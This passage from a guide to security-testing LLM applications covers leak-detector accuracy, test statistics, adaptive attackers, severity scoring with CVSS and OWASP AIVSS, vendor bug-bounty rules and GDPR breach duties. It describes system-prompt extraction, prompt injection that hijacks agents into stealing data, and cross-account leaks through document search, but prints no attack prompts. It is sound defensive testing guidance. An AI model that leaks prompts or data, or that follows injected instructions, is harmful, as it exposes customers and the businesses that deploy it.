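Before relying on a detector, a tester can label about 100 replies by hand and compare those labels with the detector's verdicts. Ideally, two people should label the replies independently. Microsoft measures agreement among PyRIT's human reviewers, and between them and the judge model, using a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and anything above 0.8 is strong. If the people often disagree, the test needs a clearer definition of a leak before anyone tries to improve the judge.

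### What no leaks in 300 attempts means

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to extract the shop's system prompt and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the probability of seeing no leaks would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At a leak rate of p = 1%, the chance of seeing no leaks in 300 independent attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or just under 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.

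A 1% leak rate may sound low, but an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of causing a leak only if the leak rate per attempt is below about 0.051%. Showing that with the same confidence would take roughly 5,800 test attempts without a leak. Moving a password out of the prompt takes less work than running that many tests.

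The calculation also assumes that the detector catches every leak. If it catches only half of them, 300 attempts without an alarm put the upper limit on the leak rate at about 2%.

A bigger problem is that scanner attempts often aren't independent. With garak's default settings, 300 replies may come from only 30 prompts, each sent ten times. A model that refuses a prompt once will often refuse it again, especially at a temperature of zero, where it nearly always gives the same answer. In the worst case the tester has only 30 independent attempts, which give an upper limit of about 10%. Using 300 different prompts is better, although slight variations on one prompt may still succeed or fail together.

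### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the tester collects 10,000 replies, of which 0.5% contain a leak. The detector catches 95% of leaks (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of harmless replies (its specificity).

| | Leaks | Harmless replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47.5 | 199 | 246.5 |
| Passed | 2.5 | 9,751 | 9,753.5 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

About 19% of the alarms (47.5 / 246.5) are real. A report that counted every alarm as a leak would give a leak rate of about 2.5%, five times the true rate. Harmless replies are so much more common than leaks that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

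Published detector scores can hide the problem. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of leaks that the detector catches. It rates scores above 0.8 as "excellent" and scores from 0.2 to 0.4 as "poor". The detector in this example would score 0.96 on a benchmark with equal numbers of leaks and harmless replies, but only 0.32 on the 10,000 replies, even though its error rates are the same. A tester therefore needs the sensitivity and specificity, or at least the proportion of leaks in the benchmark.

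Reading the 247 or so flagged replies would remove the false alarms and might take an afternoon. A second detector could reduce the work. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 92% of the replies flagged by both would be real leaks, but the pair would catch only 90% of leaks instead of 95%. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

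Only two or three of the 9,753 passed replies contain a missed leak, so checking a random sample of 200 has about a 5% chance of finding any. The tester can instead add 100 known leaks to the replies, some copied exactly and others paraphrased or encoded, and count how many the detector catches.

### Fixed probes and adaptive attackers

The upper limit of 1% applies only to attempts like those in the test. An attacker who adapts each message to what has worked so far may succeed much more often.

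Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 tokens, so a scanner can try only a tiny fraction of them. A good set of probes therefore covers the main techniques, but Damianakis and Psounis found that widely used agent benchmarks leave some techniques untested. In LLMail-Inject, a public competition, attackers favoured the techniques that those benchmarks underrepresent.

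Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another competition achieved their goal. But an attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning from earlier attempts.

The measured failure rate also depends on the attack method. Manu and colleagues tested Phi-3 with two automated methods, EOGen and RL-GOAL, and counted how often the model's output reached at least twice the length of its context window. This happened in 25.2% of attempts with EOGen and 64.3% with RL-GOAL. A company that tested only with EOGen would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the model was to RL-GOAL.

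Fixed probes are still useful for comparing two versions of an application, because both receive the same attacks. But a test should also include an adaptive attacker with a fixed budget, such as a person with two days or an agent like JustAsk with 100 attempts per target. For an adaptive attacker, the number of attempts before the first leak is a useful result, but the formula for independent attempts doesn't apply, because each attempt depends on the ones before it.

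### When a result expires

A scan's results apply only to the application as it was on the day of the test. Newer models aren't always safer. garak's developers still explain its reports with an old example in which ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded attacks than an earlier GPT-3 model. Changing the system prompt can also make some attacks work better, as Sahu and colleagues found when they rewrote theirs. New documents and tools can create leaks even if the model and prompt stay the same.

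A small fixed set of probes takes little effort to run, so the company can run it after every change. A new model, a new tool or a major change to the prompt justifies repeating the full test, including the adaptive part. If the provider can update the model without changing its name, the company should also run the small set on a schedule.

Relative scores can change even if the application doesn't. In garak's *Calibration*, the developers explain that they compare a target's pass rate with those of a group of other models:

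Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate) / standard deviation

Suppose the other models pass 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the target passes 50% of the time. Its Z-score is +2, which garak labels "much better than average", even though the target fails half the time. If the developers later replace the weaker models in the group, the score will fall without any change in the target. Testers should therefore report the actual pass rate and include the Z-score only as a supplement, if at all.

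### What a repeatable test has to record

To repeat a test, somebody else needs:

- the date, the exact model version, the system prompt, and the tools and documents connected to it;
- the temperature, reasoning setting, output cap and rate limits;
- the scanner's version, every prompt it sent and any random seed, or the adaptive attacker's method and budget;
- the detector's settings and threshold and, for a judge, its model and full instructions;
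- the number of different prompts, replies per prompt, errors, alarms and confirmed leaks.

For example, a tester might write:

> On 5 October we sent 300 different extraction prompts, once each, to version 4.2 of the assistant at its normal temperature. Six requests timed out. The canary appeared in none of the other 294 replies. We searched only for the exact canary, so we would have missed paraphrases.

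The tester should also keep the replies themselves. Erez and colleagues could compare detectors fairly because each one judged the same text, and a company can use its saved replies to make the same comparison when a better detector becomes available. The saved replies may contain real personal data, though, so the company has to restrict access and decide when to delete them.

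## Rating and reporting a finding

Once a tester has confirmed a failure, the company has to decide how urgently to fix it. That depends on what leaked or what the company lost, who can cause the failure, how often an attempt works, and what an attacker could do next.

Microsoft's severity classification for online services sorts data into four classes, with customer data, payment data and software tokens in the highest and a postcode not linked to anyone in the third. Its separate classification for AI systems also takes into account what the victim has to do. A prompt injection that steals another user's data is rated Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click something.

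In its Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule excludes flukes, but also less reliable attacks that would succeed if repeated. A report of a finding should therefore give the success rate and the number of attempts the application allows.

### What CVSS misses

Security teams usually score flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 4.0, the score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access and help the attacker needs, and how badly the flaw harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Teams rate damage to other systems separately, which is useful when, for example, a leaked password opens a database.

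CVSS has no field for a success rate. An assessor can record that an attack is complex or needs special conditions, but each of those fields has only two values. An extraction that works once in 50 attempts can therefore get the same score as one that works every time. DREAD, the method Zahid and colleagues used, does at least include a rating for reproducibility.

Financial loss is a bigger problem for CVSS. If an attacker runs up the $4,600 daily bill from the earlier example without slowing the service, the CVSS score is 0. One assessor might stretch "availability" to include the budget and another might not, so their scores would not be comparable.

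### What OWASP's scoring system adds

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, raises a CVSS 4.0 score according to what the agent can do. The reasoning is that a database flaw is worse in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool.

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten properties: autonomy, tools, control through ordinary language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changeable identity, work with other agents, and ability to modify itself. The score is then:

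uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the shop's assistant shows one customer's record to another, and an assessor gives this leak a CVSS score of 7.1. The assistant scores one point each for issuing refunds unaided, acting on plain-language requests and having long-term memory. It scores half a point each for tools, context, unpredictability and opacity, for a total of 5. With a working exploit, the uplift is 2.9 × 0.5 × 0.97 ≈ 1.4. Without mitigations, the final score is 7.1 + 1.4 = 8.5.

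The formula has some odd results. In the same assistant, a finding with a CVSS score of 0 gets 10 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 4.85, which rounds to 4.9 (Medium). That is reasonable for the $4,600 bill, but a leaked instruction to sound cheerful would get the same score. OWASP may not intend anyone to score findings that start at 0, but then AIVSS can't be used to score the bill. Unpredictability describes the agent, not how often the attack worked, and adds at most 0.28 to the leaked record's score.

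Rating the mitigations as strong also limits every score to 6.7, so no finding can be High. The leaked record's score would fall to 5.7, below its CVSS score, which OWASP calls the risk floor. A tester who extracted the record despite the mitigations has good reason not to rate them as strong.

OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and tells assessors to compare severity bands, not decimals, and never to average scores. It is also developing a decision-tree method to use alongside AIVSS. For now, the ten properties are more useful than the number. If most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or shortening its memory.

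### Is a leaked system prompt a vulnerability?

Microsoft says that extracting a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". OWASP also says that a prompt isn't a secret. Some developers act on this view by publishing their system prompts, as Anthropic does for its Claude apps and xAI has done for Grok.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, treat a prompt leak as a vulnerability. They call system prompts critical intellectual property and argue that an attacker can use an extracted prompt to copy a service at almost no cost. Two other arguments for treating a leak as a vulnerability are that prompts may contain secrets and that they help with later attacks.

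The argument from secrets is the easiest to settle, because both sides agree that a leaked password is serious. They disagree only on whether the finding is the leak or the decision to put a password in the prompt. Both belong in the report, but the password needs fixing first.

The argument that a leaked prompt helps later attacks has some experimental support, since Li and colleagues found that injections worked more often with an extracted prompt. OWASP describes an attacker who reads a prompt's ban on running code and then uses prompt injection to get round it. But as with the bank's transaction limit, the underlying weakness is that the system relies on the prompt for protection. A tester can raise the rating of that weakness because the leak makes it easier to exploit.

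The best argument for calling a prompt leak itself a vulnerability is that a competitor can copy the prompt. Anthropic and xAI lose little by publishing their prompts, because a competitor still doesn't have their models. A small company that built its product by writing instructions for somebody else's model may lose most of what it sells. Whether the leak is a vulnerability therefore depends on the owner, and a tester can ask before the test whether the company would mind publishing the prompt. If it wouldn't, the leak alone merits at most a note in the report.

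### What the vendors accept

Bounty programmes pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. Their rules are a poor guide to severity, since a company may exclude a flaw to avoid tests that would disrupt its customers. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes both prompt leaks and denial of service, even though outages can be harmful.

| Vendor | System prompt extraction | Personal data | Denial of service |
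|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Accepted only if the prompt contains sensitive information (2023 criteria) | Accepts leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval | Accepted if persistent |
| Microsoft | Not a vulnerability | Rated by type of data and route | Outside the Copilot bounty; some cases assessed individually |
| OpenAI | Not named; proprietary information is in scope | Accepts reliable theft through agents; access faults go to the security bounty | Testers must not disrupt systems |
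| Anthropic | Publishes its Claude apps' prompts | Covers technical flaws in its own systems | Excluded |

Google (2023) set out its rule on prompts in its first criteria for AI reports. It launched a separate AI programme in October 2025. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, staff had admitted that the scope wasn't always clear. SecurityWeek lists persistent denial of service among the attacks the new programme accepts. The word "persistent" probably excludes a flood that ends when the attacker stops sending messages.

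Microsoft rates a leak of personal data according to how it happened. If a missing access check exposes another customer's sensitive data, Microsoft rates the flaw Critical, and the Copilot bounty pays $20,000 for a complete report. If an attacker reconstructs the same data from a model trained on it, the rating is Important and the award is $4,000, even though the person whose data leaked may be equally exposed. Incomplete reports earn a tenth as much.

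OpenAI's rules leave it unclear whether a leak of its own system prompts counts as a valid finding. Its safety programme accepts reports of flaws that expose proprietary information, which might include a system prompt. Its security bounty excludes made-up secrets, as well as problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they have a directly verifiable security impact. A researcher who comes across other people's data must stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

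Anthropic's bug bounty excludes denial-of-service attacks and missing rate limits on addresses that don't require a login. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical vulnerabilities in its internet-facing systems, which should include a fault that shows one user's chat to another user.

None of these programmes covers a shop's own application just because it uses the vendor's model. The shop has to write its own rules and decide who receives the reports.

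### Duties under the GDPR

If personal data leaks, a company covered by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may have legal duties whatever severity score it gives the leak. The GDPR defines a personal-data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, accidental or unlawful disclosure of personal data. This definition doesn't require an attacker.

The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must generally also tell the people affected. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report. A supplier that processes the data on the controller's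 behalf must inform the controller without undue delay.

The notification describes what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. The company can send some of this later, so it doesn't have to finish its investigation within three days.

A leak of a tester's planted record exposes no real person's data, but the same fault may already have shown real customers' records to strangers. The tester should therefore report the leak the same day instead of saving it for the final report, and the company should search its logs for earlier cases.

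A leak between accounts fits the definition of a breach well. The company had a duty to keep the accounts apart, it knows whose record leaked, and its logs may show who received it. A memorised record is harder for several reasons:

- The model may have worked exactly as its developers trained it to, so it's debatable whether there was a breach of security.
- If another company trained the model, the two companies may disagree about which of them is responsible as controller.
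- The tester may be unable to show whether the model memorised the address or guessed it.
- Nobody can list everyone whose data the model might reveal, so the company can't give a reliable number of people affected.

The recipient may not know whether the address is real, either. Microsoft counts this kind of disclosure as a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy. Even so, the company that runs the assistant can't ignore the finding, because the address may still be personal data and its owner may have a right to have it corrected or erased. A data protection lawyer will need the tester's evidence and control results to decide whether to notify the authority.

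### Four findings rated

The ratings below are for a shop's assistant that any customer can use.

**A leaked prompt without secrets rates Low.** Any customer can extract it, perhaps every time, but it contains only advice on tone and the public returns policy. The first fix is to check that ordinary software enforces any important rule in the prompt. If the wording is what the company sells, the rating rises to Medium or High, depending on how much a competitor would gain.

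**A leaked prompt that contains a working credential rates Critical.** The password opens the customer database from the internet, so one successful extraction could expose every customer, and even a 1% success rate wouldn't lower the rating. To confirm that the password works, the tester should get the company's permission and log in once without opening any records. The company should revoke the password before anyone works on the prompt, then check the database logs for access by strangers, which could start the 72-hour clock. A password that gave only read access to public product descriptions would rate Low or Medium.

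**A customer's record shown in another account** is best rated Critical while the fault is live, because ordinary questions can trigger it and the company can't undo the disclosure. Microsoft's classification gives Critical, while the AIVSS example gave 8.5, or High. The first fix is to switch off the feature that leaks, such as memory or document search, until it checks permissions. The company should keep the logs to find out whom the fault affected.

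**An input that multiplies cost eighty times is rated High without spending limits and Medium with them.** This is the input behind the $4,600 daily bill. Capping each reply at 2,000 tokens would cut that bill to $288, and a daily budget of 100,000 output tokens per account would cut it to $1, so the account budget is the best first fix, followed by the cap and a limit on total spending. If the shop runs its own server and a load test shows that customers lose the service, the finding is High even with a spending limit.

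Each rating depends on facts that may change, so the report should state them. For the third finding, a tester might write:

> We rate this finding critical. On 6 October, we asked ordinary questions about returns from test account B and, in 14 of 50 attempts, received a note planted in test account A's order. Document search returned the note without checking permissions. We saw no real customer's data, but we haven't searched the logs for earlier leaks. The first fix is to switch off search for order notes.
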